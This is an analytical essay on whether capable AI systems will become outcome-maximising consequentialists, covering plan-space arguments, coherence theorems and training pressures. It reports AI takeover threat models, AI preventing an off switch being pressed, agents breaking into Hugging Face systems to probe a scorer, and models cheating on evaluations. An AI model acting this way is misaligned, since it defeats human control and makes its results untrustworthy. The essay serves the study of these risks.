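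The person keeping a promise is harder to classify. Suppose she has agreed to help a friend move house and then gets an offer of well-paid work for the same day. She turns it down, looks up the trains and plans her journey around a closed station. She is searching for actions that will get her there, but she goes because she promised. If she went only to protect her reputation, she would be acting for an outcome, and her behaviour would look the same to an observer.

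Whether a language model plans seems to vary from task to task. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) looked for planning inside Gemma-2-2B, a small model, as it wrote short programs. Roughly, the model counted as planning if it represented something it would write later and that representation influenced what it wrote before then. Gemma planned on some tasks, sometimes towards a wrong answer, and improvised on others. The researchers found no clear rule for when it did which.

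Even this planning does not meet the definition, because a model that chooses one line of code to suit a later line is planning its own text and may have no preference about whether the software works. A coding agent can also write out a plan, run the tests and revise the plan when they fail, so much of the search happens in the text it writes. Gillen regards this search as a separate algorithm running on top of the language model and warns that it may generalise differently from the model.

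### When everything counts as an outcome

If an outcome can include the agent's own conduct, every agent is a consequentialist. The woman who kept her promise would have preferred the outcome "I kept my promise", an AI that never lies would prefer "I acted honestly", and one that shuts down on request would prefer "I did as they asked". Similarly, we can construct a utility function to fit any behaviour. The claim that capable AI systems will be consequentialists would then be true, but it would give us no reason to expect any particular behaviour from them.

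Consequentializing a moral rule means converting it into a ranking of outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it's now standard to count an act itself as part of its outcome, along with everything else that would be true if someone performed it. We can therefore rank the outcomes of the acts a rule permits above the outcomes of the acts it forbids. Sometimes the ranking has to differ from person to person. Most people think that Abe shouldn't break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, although two broken promises seem worse than one. Abe's ranking fits this judgment only if it gives more weight to his own promise than to theirs.

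Some philosophers conclude that the distinction between consequentialist and other moral theories is empty, and others dismiss theories converted into consequentialist form as gimmicks. We can also convert in the other direction, turning utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by assuming that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximises happiness. Since we can describe the same verdicts either way, being able to describe an agent as a consequentialist is no evidence about why it acts.

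The dispute about minds has the same problem. One commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* objects that preferences about whole histories are still preferences about consequences in the physical world. Byrnes had taken Yudkowsky to expect pure consequentialism, but later added a note to *Foom & Doom 2* acknowledging that he may have misread Yudkowsky. Arbital's definition doesn't settle the dispute, because it doesn't specify what can count as an outcome.

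From here on, "outcome" means a state of the world after a course of action ends, described without reference to who brought it about or how. "The software works" and "humans are in control next year" are outcomes, but "I wrote the software without cheating" and "humans stayed in control throughout" are not. Under this definition, the claim about capable AI could be false, because a system might do very hard things while also caring how it does them.

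The restriction has to cover how we describe the final state, because the future contains traces of the past. Otherwise, an agent could rank final states by whether their records and memories show that it had been honest, and "I acted honestly" would count as an outcome again. A commenter on Byrnes's post goes further, arguing that because physics is reversible, an AI could in principle rank final states by the histories that led to them.

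Some of what people want from an AI depends on what would happen if they acted differently, rather than on a final state or an event along the way. One example from the same discussion is the ability to switch an AI off whenever they want, which depends on what would happen if they tried, even if they never do. An AI that only wanted to avoid ever disobeying the off switch could satisfy that preference by preventing anyone from pressing it.

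## The argument that hard tasks lead to consequentialist plans

A system might do very hard things while also caring how it does them, so anyone who expects capable AI to be consequentialist has to explain why hard tasks would favour consequentialism. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raymond Arnold paraphrases an explanation by John Wentworth, which is about plans and doesn't depend on what kind of mind produces them.

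### From hard goals to unfriendly plans

Wentworth starts from instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means, such as resources and self-preservation, are useful for many different final goals. He counts consequentialism as another such means. Predicting the results of actions and choosing accordingly is a fairly simple method that helps with almost any goal, so things that are good at achieving goals tend to work roughly that way.

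He then imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. He says most of the plans that might work involve consequentialist reasoning and acquiring resources. Consequentialism takes little information to describe but human values take a lot, so most ways of acquiring resources will conflict with those values. Most of the working plans will therefore be bad for people.

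To illustrate the step about information, suppose that gathering money, laboratories and computers could harm people in 30 separate ways, and that a plan needs a specific precaution against each. There are about a billion possible combinations of precautions, and only the one that includes all 30 is completely safe. Almost all the plans are therefore unsafe, even though nobody prefers them.

Arnold had first blamed inner optimisers, which are goal-pursuing processes that training might accidentally create inside a model. Wentworth responds with the example of an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whose developers have done everything they can to make it honest and easy to inspect. If they ask it for a plan to cure cancer, it gives them one that would work, and that plan probably involves consequentialist agents acquiring power. The danger comes from the search for a working plan,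 which will probably find a hostile one long before a friendly one, even if the oracle has no motive to harm anyone.

In their 2021 conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever will actually lead to more paperclips. The machine doesn't think or want anything, but if killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, it may produce outputs that kill them. Yudkowsky argued that the danger comes from facts about the world, so it doesn't depend on how the search works internally.

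Ngo suggested a system that only writes plans for people to look at and never carries them out. Yudkowsky asked what would make it safe. If the output is a DNA sequence for a tiny machine, he saw no obvious difference between the AI sending it straight to a laboratory and a person retyping it into an email. He told Ngo that the work is consequentialist, whatever kind of system does it.

Ngo still distinguished between two systems. One takes a description of a situation and a goal, and works out a plan that would achieve the goal in that situation. The other chooses what to say as a means to its own goals. Yudkowsky agreed that the first was possible and might be somewhat safer. But he said that if someone describes the real world to it, it becomes the dangerous system without any internal change.

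Ngo's distinction matters because a consequentialist, as defined earlier, ranks outcomes and acts on the ranking, while a planner that answers any question it is asked may have no ranking of its own. So even if every step of the plan-space argument holds, it follows only that plans for hard tasks are likely to be dangerous to carry out, not that the system that wrote them prefers any outcome.

### Reading the plans first

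Arnold argues that reading the oracle's plans and using only the friendly ones may not work. A developer may not be able to tell which plans are friendly, and even if she can, she may have to read an enormous number before she finds a good one. He is unsure whether training the oracle to propose only reasonable-looking plans would help, because it might learn to propose harmful plans that look reasonable.

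The first answer gets stronger as good plans get rarer. One commenter imagines a reviewer who mistakes one in a million harmful plans for a good one. If there are 100 harmful plans for each good one, she accepts about 10,000 good plans for every harmful one. If there are 10⁵⁰ harmful plans for each good one, she accepts about 10⁴⁴ harmful plans for every good one, so her approval is almost no evidence that a plan is good. A second check may not help much, because a plan that fooled her once may well fool her again.

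Another commenter calculates that if one plan in a hundred million is good, and each takes ten hours to judge, finding a good one takes about 100,000 years. Arnold's second answer is that the reviewer can say which of two bad plans is better, without waiting for a good one. Developers can then train a reward model on her choices and optimise the oracle against it. Researchers used comparisons like these to teach an AI to do a backflip.

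The commenter who proposes this measures the difficulty of finding a good plan in bits. Finding one good plan in a hundred takes about 7 bits of selection and finding one in ten billion takes about 33, which is a difference of degree. The commenter guesses that real tasks would need between 1,000 and 100,000 bits, and still expects the obstacle to be the resources required. Others point out that some answers are easy to check but very hard to find, such as the input that produces a given output from a hash function, which scrambles data in a way that is hard to reverse.

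A reward model also makes the first problem worse, because heavy optimisation against it will favour plans that it scores too highly, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. A developer who wants to avoid this has to go back to reading the plans herself.

### How the search samples plans

The claim that "most plans" are unfriendly has no definite meaning until we say how likely the search is to propose each plan. One commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* thinks Wentworth should have said "most simple plans". For every plan to build a powerful consequentialist and let it solve the problem, there should be a much longer plan that lists the actions the consequentialist would have taken. If long plans count as much as short ones, the plans that delegate the work are not obviously the majority. Another commenter replies that when there are infinitely many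 plans, we have to weight them somehow anyway, and any weighting will favour simple ones.

The kind of plan the oracle can propose also matters. Suppose it can only propose a chemical mixture to inject into a patient. A mixture containing tiny robots that seize power and then research a cure would technically qualify, but it needs an enormous number of parts to work together, so the bad proposals would mostly be drugs that kill both the cancer and the patient. If the oracle can only propose a computer program to run on a server, the program would have to gain a good deal of influence before it could treat anybody, and it could then much more easily take more than it needs.

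Neither example matches how a language model proposes plans. A model trained on human writing tends to propose what people would propose. Suppose that one in 10,000 of its proposals for curing a disease would work through ordinary research, and one in a billion would work by seizing the world's laboratories. Among the plans that work, those using ordinary research would outnumber those that seize laboratories by 100,000 to one.

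If the disease is much harder to cure, ordinary research might work only once in a trillion proposals. If seizing the laboratories still works once in a billion, successful hostile plans outnumber successful ordinary ones by a thousand to one, even though the model proposes plans exactly as before. On this reading, a task is hard when the kinds of plan people would write hardly ever succeed. The developers then have to search so far into the model's unusual proposals that they reach the hostile ones. This is a better argument than one about all possible plans, but it depends on both success rates, and nobody has measured them for a task like curing cancer.

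### Plans that contain a reasoner

In the comments, Nate Soares, who moderated the 2021 conversations, gives a more precise reason for expecting working plans to involve consequentialism. A complete plan would have to cover every surprise that might come up. A biology project with 20 experiments and ten possible results for each has 10²⁰ possible sequences of results. The instruction "run an experiment, think about the result and choose the next one" is much shorter, but it works only if something does the thinking. Soares describes reasoners as a way of compressing plans.

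An oracle given such a task may find no plan, or run out of time and memory. Otherwise, it can propose a plan that runs a reasoner, in which case the developers need to align that reasoner. Or it can ask for new observations as they arrive and recommend one step at a time, in which case they need to align the oracle itself, and calling it an oracle doesn't make this easier.

Other commenters tried the idea on chess, asking whether a perfect book could let a beginner beat the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen without calculating during the game. One of them followed the most predictable replies in a well-known opening and found that an opponent would stay on the expected path for six moves about 20% of the time. At that rate, a 30-move plan would fit about one game in 3,000. The commenter who had thought such a book might work gave up on that approach.

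Soares concedes that a huge amount of fast trial and error could plausibly cure cancer without a reasoner in the plan, and that some plans can be compressed a good deal without a full reasoner. The reasoner could also be human. An oracle could tell scientists to run an experiment and then decide for themselves what to do next, as they do now. This works only if the scientists can understand the results well enough to continue, so it helps less as the science gets further beyond them.

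### Putting other tasks in place of cancer

Ngo tested the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. From easiest to hardest, they were winning a chess game against a grandmaster, writing a Shakespeare-level poem, solving the Riemann hypothesis (an open problem connected with prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the United States, solving the alignment problem and taking over the galaxy.

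The argument has the same form for each task, but Ngo thinks it clearly fails for chess, very likely fails for the poem and probably fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He is willing to grant that it works for the galaxy. Whether it works must therefore depend on some feature of the task, and we can't tell from the argument what that feature is or whether curing cancer has it.

One commenter suggests that a task is safe if it is easy or isolated from the real world. Ngo asks why danger should start at that particular level of difficulty and real-world contact, rather than at half or ten times that level. Another commenter gives a more useful test, based on what developers can specify or verify. They can build a safe chess program because it can only make chess moves and they can state its goal exactly. For a system that understands more of the world, they must either specify everything they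 want in that larger world or verify that the system's outputs won't cause a disaster.

Founding a billion-dollar company fails this test. A commenter jokes that the easiest way to do it is to start a modest software business and then cause hyperinflation. An algorithm that is very good at trading shares might build such a company without understanding people, but this is less plausible if the company has to sell a real product against strong competitors. An AI that can work out how to outwit competitors may be close to realising that it could outwit people in general.

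Some replies argue that even chess is unsafe for a general AI. An oracle that knows about the outside world and looks for the plan most likely to work might tell the player to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid. The grandmaster would then realise that the player knows about his affair, and lose on purpose.

Ngo agrees that a highly agentic and intelligent AI would behave badly when given almost any task, so he thinks its behaviour reveals very little about any particular task. He also agrees that more agentic systems would do the tasks better. But a system can be very good at chess without being highly agentic, so selecting for very good chess need not produce a highly agentic system.

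### How agentic the first capable system will be

Ngo asks how agentic the first AI able to do each task will be. By "agentic" he means, roughly, being good at things like taking over the world. Humans took over the world before solving the Riemann hypothesis because evolution made us better suited to building civilisations than to doing mathematics. An AI with a different history might be far better at science than at gaining power. Ngo accepts that this reasoning is useful only up to a point, because a general enough AI could take over the world even if that was one of its weaker skills.

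In the 2021 conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how separate these skills can be. Ngo pointed out that our ancestors spent their days surviving rather than solving mathematics problems. The genome also carries so little knowledge that each person has to relearn what their parents knew, which favours general learning. AI training needn't share either feature. Yudkowsky compared the problem to building an AI that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones. Developers might teach it to refuse to drive blue cars, but the two skills have too much in common for the AI to have one without the other.

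Yudkowsky thought people who don't know what two tasks have in common will overestimate how easily an AI could learn one without the other. Ngo replied that ignorance can also have the opposite effect, because we tend to lump human abilities together when we don't know how they work. Someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, for example, might expect anything that could see to be able to hear. Yudkowsky agreed. Both biases seem real, so we can't use either to judge how closely science and gaining power are linked.

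Yudkowsky made an exception for formal mathematics. He thought a system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising many shallow patterns and searching very widely. People doing mathematics set themselves goals, such as proving one result on the way to another, but a fairly simple program outside the network could direct the search instead.

Science worried Yudkowsky more. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment to distinguish between them is already a kind of planning. He thought it would be less dangerous for an AI to analyse data from a particle collider that it neither built nor ran. Ngo saw this as a matter of degree, since good science needs much less influence over the world than running a company does. Yudkowsky answered that the amount matters less than having the ability at all, just as making one mRNA vaccine would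 be nearly as hard for someone in the sixteenth century as making a hundred million.

Yudkowsky and Ngo also had different uses for AI in mind. Yudkowsky wanted a pivotal act, an action drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He said he would switch to theorem-proving immediately if a machine-checked proof could achieve that, but he knew of no such proof, and he thought any plan powerful enough would require understanding a lot of complicated reality. Ngo hoped that a less agentic system could do alignment research or help persuade governments to slow down. Evidence about how minds work can't resolve this part of the dispute, because it is about which tasks people need AI to do.

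Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any of his replies as his main argument, because he chose them to suit the person he was talking to. In a later conversation, the blogger Scott Alexander asked him how consequentialist existing systems were. Yudkowsky thought GPT-2, an early language model, was probably far less consequentialist than a person. It imitated text well, he said, but a blender can blend apples well without having that goal. He would think differently about a blender that spat out oranges, got off the counter and broke into a cupboard for apples, especially if it managed this in several different houses.

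He considered programs like AlphaGo, which plays Go, more consequentialist than people usually are, because the programs search through possible moves. But AlphaGo searches only over moves on the board. It would be much more worrying if, without being trained to, it lost on purpose to lure people into more games or copied itself onto other computers to win more often. How agentic a system is therefore depends on both how much it searches for ways to get results and how much of the world it searches over.

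Alexander also asked about an AI trained to collect achievements in the video game Minecraft. Yudkowsky said developers might be able to do this safely, even with an AI of roughly human general ability, if the training environment matched the one where they used the AI, the objective covered everything they wanted, and nothing the AI did in training could harm them or the wider system. Chess programs come close to meeting these conditions. Yudkowsky knew of no task that met them and could also protect the world from other AI systems.

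### Consequentialism as an abstraction

Ngo raised a broader objection when he and Yudkowsky resumed their conversation. Yudkowsky had earlier put great weight on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI becomes much more capable by repeatedly improving itself, but AI had since advanced a long way without it. Ngo thought consequentialism might similarly prove to be a powerful idea that applies less neatly to real systems and leaves out much of what happens before anyone builds a highly consequentialist one.

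Yudkowsky replied that his earlier argument about recursive self-improvement hadn't been wrong, but that developers had first found a more boring way to make progress, by using far more computing power. He agreed that another surprise was quite possible before AI reached human generality, but said that counting on a particular helpful surprise was like expecting to win the lottery because the first number came up. Ngo answered that predicting extinction requires a further premise, that nothing else will make consequentialism much less relevant first, and that any surprise counts against this premise, even if we can't say what it will be.

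### What AI systems had done by late 2026

AI could play chess very well without pursuing goals outside the board long before Ngo asked about the first task, so the answer to his question was already known. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained doesn't even search through its opponent's possible replies. The Riemann hypothesis remains unproved, so it doesn't yet provide a similar example.

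Other mathematical results could also be informative, because a computer can check a formal proof regardless of who produced it. But a correct proof doesn't show how much people directed the system or how it would behave on other tasks. It is even harder to verify that an AI founded a company, since people may have chosen the product, raised the money or corrected the AI's mistakes. A company's announcement that its AI has made a discovery or run a business can't settle Ngo's question unless outsiders can examine how the AI did the work.

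The most detailed evidence comes from software, although it wasn't on Ngo's list. In 2021, Ngo imagined an AI that could do scientific experiments for hours or days but lost track of what it was doing over a week or a month, because its training had never required a longer memory. Yudkowsky answered by citing a language model that, as he remembered it, had trained on passages of about 380 tokens and then handled about 4,000. He wouldn't have been surprised by a further tenfold increase.

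METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol can't settle whether AI still has this limit, because they depend heavily on how METR treats the model's cheating. They are also based on how long a person would need for each task, so they don't directly measure how long the AI can stay on course.

The break-in at Hugging Face fits Wentworth's argument better than anything a chess program has done, because agents with a hard technical task went outside the task to gain access to another company's systems. One commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* had suggested asking whether it is easier for an AI to solve the problem directly with safe methods or to seek power first. The attack was linked to unsolved tasks, as this comparison would predict. But the agents were mostly trying to understand the scorer, a much narrower aim than power over people.

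Easier tasks can have the same problem, as when Claude Opus 4.8 copied fixes that it could mostly have written itself. So a task's absolute difficulty matters less than its difficulty relative to the available shortcuts.

This evidence can more easily count against the need for agency than for it. A narrow program that beats grandmasters proves that chess doesn't require an agent with broad goals. If an agent is the first AI to finish a long software project, that doesn't prove the project required one, because its developers set out to build an agent. A commenter on Arnold's post expected developers to do this because an AI that can act broadly in the world has enormous economic value. Ngo hoped that the first AI able to do some crucial task would not be very agentic. If companies build agents first because customers want them, that AI could be very agentic even if the task doesn't require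 it.

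## Whether coherence theorems make capable agents maximisers

A separate argument for expecting consequentialists starts from the idea that a capable agent won't throw away things it values. An agent whose choices are inconsistent can lose money or time for nothing, and coherence theorems seem to show that the only way to avoid this is to maximise expected utility. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, sets out the argument in order to criticise it in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). If people could find a way to exploit an AI much smarter than they are, the AI could presumably find it too and correct it, so we should expect its choices to look coherent to us.

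### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any item for one it prefers. Starting with A, it pays $1 to swap A for C, $1 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. It now has what it started with and is $3 poorer. A trader could repeat this until the agent ran out of money, so philosophers call the scheme a money pump. No utility function fits these preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A.

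An agent that foresees the three offers can escape this simple version. Suppose that refusing an offer ends the trading. The agent knows that if it holds B, it will pay to get A. So when it holds C, it refuses B, because accepting would leave it with A, which it likes less than C. It therefore makes only the first swap and pays 1 for C, which it considers a good deal.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) requires a pump to make an agent pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. This simple pump doesn't meet that standard, and Gustafsson offers more elaborate pumps to meet it. Even a successful pump doesn't settle which preference the agent should drop, since dropping any one of the three would break the circle.

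### The expected utility theorem

The best-known result comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who proved it in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with known probabilities. A certain outcome counts as a lottery too. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
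- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when both gambles otherwise give Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.

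We can work out an agent's utilities from its choices between gambles. Suppose the coding agent could fix ten bugs, fix one bug or break the program. The scale is arbitrary, so we can set the utility of ten fixes at 10 and of a broken program at 0. Then we look for the gamble between those two outcomes that the agent likes exactly as much as one certain fix. If that gamble has a 10% chance of ten fixes, one fix has a utility of 1. We can use these utilities to predict how the agent will choose between any other gambles on the same outcomes.

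The theorem lets us summarise infinitely many choices with one number per outcome, but it doesn't restrict what those numbers are. An agent can satisfy the axioms whether it wants paperclips or wants people to switch it off.

### What the theorems assume

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem contains nothing about losses, so people connect it with exploitation by arguing that an agent that breaks an axiom would be open to a money pump, and that a capable agent would avoid this by obeying the axioms. They often call the whole argument a theorem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the results people usually cite, and he objects in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem has this conclusion.

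| Result | What it establishes | Is it about avoidable losses? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences that satisfy the four axioms maximise expected utility | No |
| Savage | Much the same, but works out the agent's probabilities from its preferences | No |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | No |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability can accept bets that guarantee a loss | Yes, but it restricts beliefs and not preferences |
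| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids being worse than another in some circumstances and better in none only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | Yes, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The missing condition is usually completeness, which rules out what Thornley calls preferential gaps. An agent facing two options has to choose something, but it can lack a preference between them, either because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will pick whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg.

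A preferential gap might seem to expose an agent to a money pump. Suppose a woman has the egg and someone offers her the album for it. She has no preference between them, so she might accept. The same person then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and $1. She has no preference between keeping the album and having the egg with $1 less, so she might accept again. She would then have the egg she started with and be $1 poorer.

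But her preferences don't require her to make both trades. Under a rule Thornley proposes, she avoids the loss by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has traded the egg for the album, she refuses to pay $1 to get the egg back. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred having the egg and $1 less to having the album. He proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The agent also needs to remember what it turned down, which an AI agent that loses its records between sessions might not.

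Wentworth suggested a simpler rule, under which she trades only for things she strictly prefers. This stops her losing a dollar, but it can make her miss a gain. Suppose she could swap the egg for the album, then the album for the egg plus $1. Under Wentworth's rule she refuses the album and never gets the extra dollar. Thornley's rule doesn't clearly help here, because it applies only to options she has already turned down.

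She can avoid both problems by considering where all the trades could lead. The possible results are the egg, the album, and the egg plus $1. She rules out the egg alone, because the egg plus $1 is better, and aims for either of the others. This works whenever the results are certain and her strict preferences don't form a cycle. Any result she can reach later was already available at the start, when she chose a result that none of the others beat, so she never has to act against a preference. An agent can therefore have incomplete preferences without wasting anything.

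### Replies to Thornley

In a reply to Thornley, Shah offers a small coherence theorem about a function that gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any one world to any other. If no series of moves that ends where it began costs the agent money overall, its preferences can't be circular. If it would pay to move from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, and would move back to the first for free, the round trip would cost it money, which the condition rules out.

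Shah acknowledges that his theorem assumes completeness, since the function gives a price for every pair of worlds. Thornley answers that the theorem also falls short of establishing transitivity, because it rules out only circular preferences. An agent might be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, yet prefer A to C. No utility function fits these preferences, even though they don't form a circle of strict preferences. By the end of the exchange, they agree on the mathematics but still disagree about whether it was a serious mistake to describe the theorems in English without mentioning completeness. Shah thinks it matters more to say whether we are assuming that the AI has goals at all.

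Another critic finds completeness reasonable and challenges Thornley to describe an intelligent, powerful and economically useful system without it. A 2025 proposal for agents that don't resist shutdown is a partial answer. Its agents would have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent would prefer a productive ten-hour run to an unproductive one, but would have no preference between running for ten hours and running for twenty. Because this is a gap in its preferences rather than indifference, making the twenty-hour run slightly more productive wouldn't make the agent prefer it, so the agent has no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown. It would otherwise maximise expected utility, ignoring how likely each length is. But developers would deliberately train agents to have this gap, so the proposal isn't evidence that agents would have such gaps by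 default.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah's original objection doesn't depend on completeness. Suppose we know what an agent would do after every possible history of events. We can construct a utility function that gives 1 point for each action the agent would take in those circumstances and 0 for any other. The agent maximises this function perfectly, however it behaves. The same problem arises when an "outcome" can include the agent's own conduct.

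A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises a utility function that rewards those twitches. We can't exploit it, because it isn't trying to keep anything. Shah argues that such a robot could even be intelligent, if some part of it predicted the future accurately but had no effect on its movements. He agrees that nobody would build one, but that is a fact about people and doesn't follow from the theorems.

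Shah's point also affects the claim that a slightly wrong objective leads to disaster. Suppose an agent's utility function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and one history in which somebody stubs a toe gets a 1 by mistake. The function is slightly wrong, but the mistake is trivial. Shah thinks the danger comes from functions that are wrong about something important, such as whether people want their experiences to be real, and that these are a small and unusual part of all possible utility functions. He still expects an agent that explicitly stores and maximises a utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple to be stored.

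*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts Shah's logic but argues that it overlooks that a system will probably look goal-directed if it's useful to model it as a maximiser. "It wants to win" helps us predict a chess program's move in a position we have never seen. By contrast, the robot's utility function is just a list of its twitches, so we can't write it down until we know what the robot will do.

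Physical limits also rule out most of the strange agents that Shah's construction allows. If an agent can observe ten different things at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories after 100 steps. No computer could store an unrelated action for each of them, so any real agent must follow some shorter rule. But that rule need not be a goal. For example, a very short program that drives a motor with random numbers produces the twitching robot.

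### The restaurant customer

In a 2017 essay on coherence, Yudkowsky describes a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap an onion pizza for a pineapple one, another cent to swap that for a mushroom one, and another to get pineapple again. The customer keeps swapping and appears to be wasting money. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes points out that this is a waste only if the customer cares which pizza he ends up eating. If he doesn't care about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, he is buying cheap entertainment and satisfying his preferences very well.

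The argument is therefore circular if we use it to prove that capable agents care about outcomes. We have to assume that the customer cares about the final pizza before we can call his behaviour a mistake, and we then conclude that an agent that avoids such mistakes will act to get the best final result. Similarly, an AI that spends extra time asking permission is wasting time if it cares only about finishing the job, but it may be doing what it wants if it also cares about asking.

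Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he usually specifies what the people in his examples care about, and that in the pizza case it is obvious. He also allowed that someone could coherently value feeling certain when making a decision, though he thought this a strange priority when lives are at stake. This is a reasonable defence of the essay, but it also confirms that the argument needs a premise about what the agent cares about.

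Byrnes thinks there are very good reasons to expect powerful AI to care about the distant future, but he objects to drawing that conclusion from coherence alone. One commenter on Shah's post, writing after the Hugging Face break-in, argues that training supplies the missing premise, because RL that scores later results would penalise an agent for going in circles and so remove a preference for circular histories. The commenter adds that agents full of such preferences would have been too disorganised to break in. Another commenter agrees that this is a good argument but points out that the conclusion now depends on how people train the AI.

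### Pressure towards coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts defends a weaker claim than the one Shah attacks, that coherence arguments can make goal-directed behaviour more likely even if they don't guarantee it. Part of the disagreement was about the word "imply" in Shah's original title, which can mean "make more likely" in ordinary English. Shah's title now uses "entail", which doesn't have that meaning.

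Suppose a company uses an AI system to rent computers. The system mainly aims to finish its jobs cheaply, but it has circular preferences between three suppliers and pays a $1 fee for each switch. If it goes round the circle a thousand times a day, it wastes $3,000 a day, so either the system or its developers have a good reason to fix the problem. After the fix, it pursues its goal more consistently. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly concludes that a system that starts with some goals is under at least some pressure to become more coherent.

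The pressure depends on how much the system stands to lose, and the twitching robot is under none. If the system switched suppliers in a circle once a year, it would lose $3, and people might not bother to fix it. Shah says a superintelligent agent may likewise leave a fault alone if correcting it isn't worth the effort.

The pressure towards coherence also doesn't have to favour goals about outcomes. If the system cares about staying within its budget and asking permission before each rental, becoming more coherent might make it better at both. Grace's argument therefore gives us some reason to expect agents with weak goals to get better at pursuing them, but little evidence about what those goals will be. One response to her makes the related point that if every possible agent counts as an expected-utility maximiser, a better argument that AI will become one doesn't explain what makes an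 agent goal-directed.

### Which agents the theorems cover

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), by the philosopher Adam Bales, examines the argument that we can predict what advanced AI will do from coherence alone. According to Harris's summary of the paper, this argument requires that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what a maximiser will do. Bales argues that all three claims are false, but he thinks working out why the argument fails can teach us something about how to model advanced AI.

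The claim that we can predict a maximiser's behaviour seems the weakest, because we also need to know what it is maximising. When we know that, coherence can be very informative. Suppose a hospital manager cares only about how many lives she saves. She spends $1 million on a treatment that will save one person and turns down another that would save ten for the same price. Moving the money would save nine more people, so she has made a mistake by her own standards, and we can predict that a more capable manager would avoid it. If she had also promised the treatment to a particular patient and cared about keeping her word, the same decision might not be a mistake.

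The expected utility theorem applies to any agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms, whether it cares about lives, promises or twitching. It implies that the agent maximises over final outcomes only if we also assume that the agent ranks lotteries by the states of the world they lead to. Money pumps give such an agent good reason to avoid circular preferences, but they don't require it to fill its preferential gaps. People worried about coherent AI usually have in mind an agent that, like the hospital manager, cares about final outcomes and has a complete ranking of them. The theorems describe how that agent would make trade-offs, but we need other evidence to tell whether a particular AI system is such an agent.

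## Whether training produces a consequentialist by default

A coherent agent can care about almost anything, so people who expect AI to care about final outcomes also need an argument about how such systems come to exist. Byrnes sets out three in *Foom & Doom 2*. AIs might compete until only pure consequentialists are left, an AI's preferences about outcomes might crowd out its other preferences, or training might select for pure consequentialists directly. Byrnes doubts that any of these arguments shows we'll get pure consequentialists. He still expects a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) to care enough about outcomes to be extremely dangerous unless someone invents new alignment methods.

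### Competition between AIs

An AI that cares only about results can use every method a more scrupulous AI would use, plus many that the scrupulous AI would reject. If AIs compete for money, computers or influence, the ones without scruples should eventually win.

Byrnes replies that he doesn't expect the contest to last. He thinks a single superintelligence will probably end up in control, and that it could get there without being a pure consequentialist. John von Neumann, like everyone, cared about more than final results, yet Byrnes is confident that an AI comparable to a million von Neumanns, thinking very fast and sharing their thoughts directly, could stop any other AI from ever coming into existence.

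This reply doesn't help if many AIs of similar ability coexist for decades. Then it matters how much scruples slow an AI's growth. Suppose an unscrupulous AI increases its resources by 10% a year. After a century it would have about 2.5 times as much as a scrupulous rival that started with the same amount and grew by 9% a year, which might still leave the rival with plenty of influence. It would have about 100 times as much as a rival that grew by 5%. Scruples can also be an advantage, since a company choosing an AI to keep its accounts may prefer one that won't falsify them.

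### Competition between preferences

One argument that training produces a consequentialist by default is that an AI that thinks hard about what it wants may find that its preferences about methods keep getting in the way of results, and drop them. Byrnes thinks this argument is probably wrong or at least overstated, though he is a bit uncertain. He objects to describing optimisation pressure as an outside force on the AI, because he thinks the AI itself does the optimising and will use only the methods it wants to use.

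Gillen worries in the comments that an AI with a preference about its own conduct may build a successor that lacks that preference. Greenblatt finds this strange. He would pass on any principle he truly endorsed, because his own future self is a kind of successor. He imagines telling an honest, loyal AI to build a successor with the same qualities, and to say so if it doesn't intend to try.

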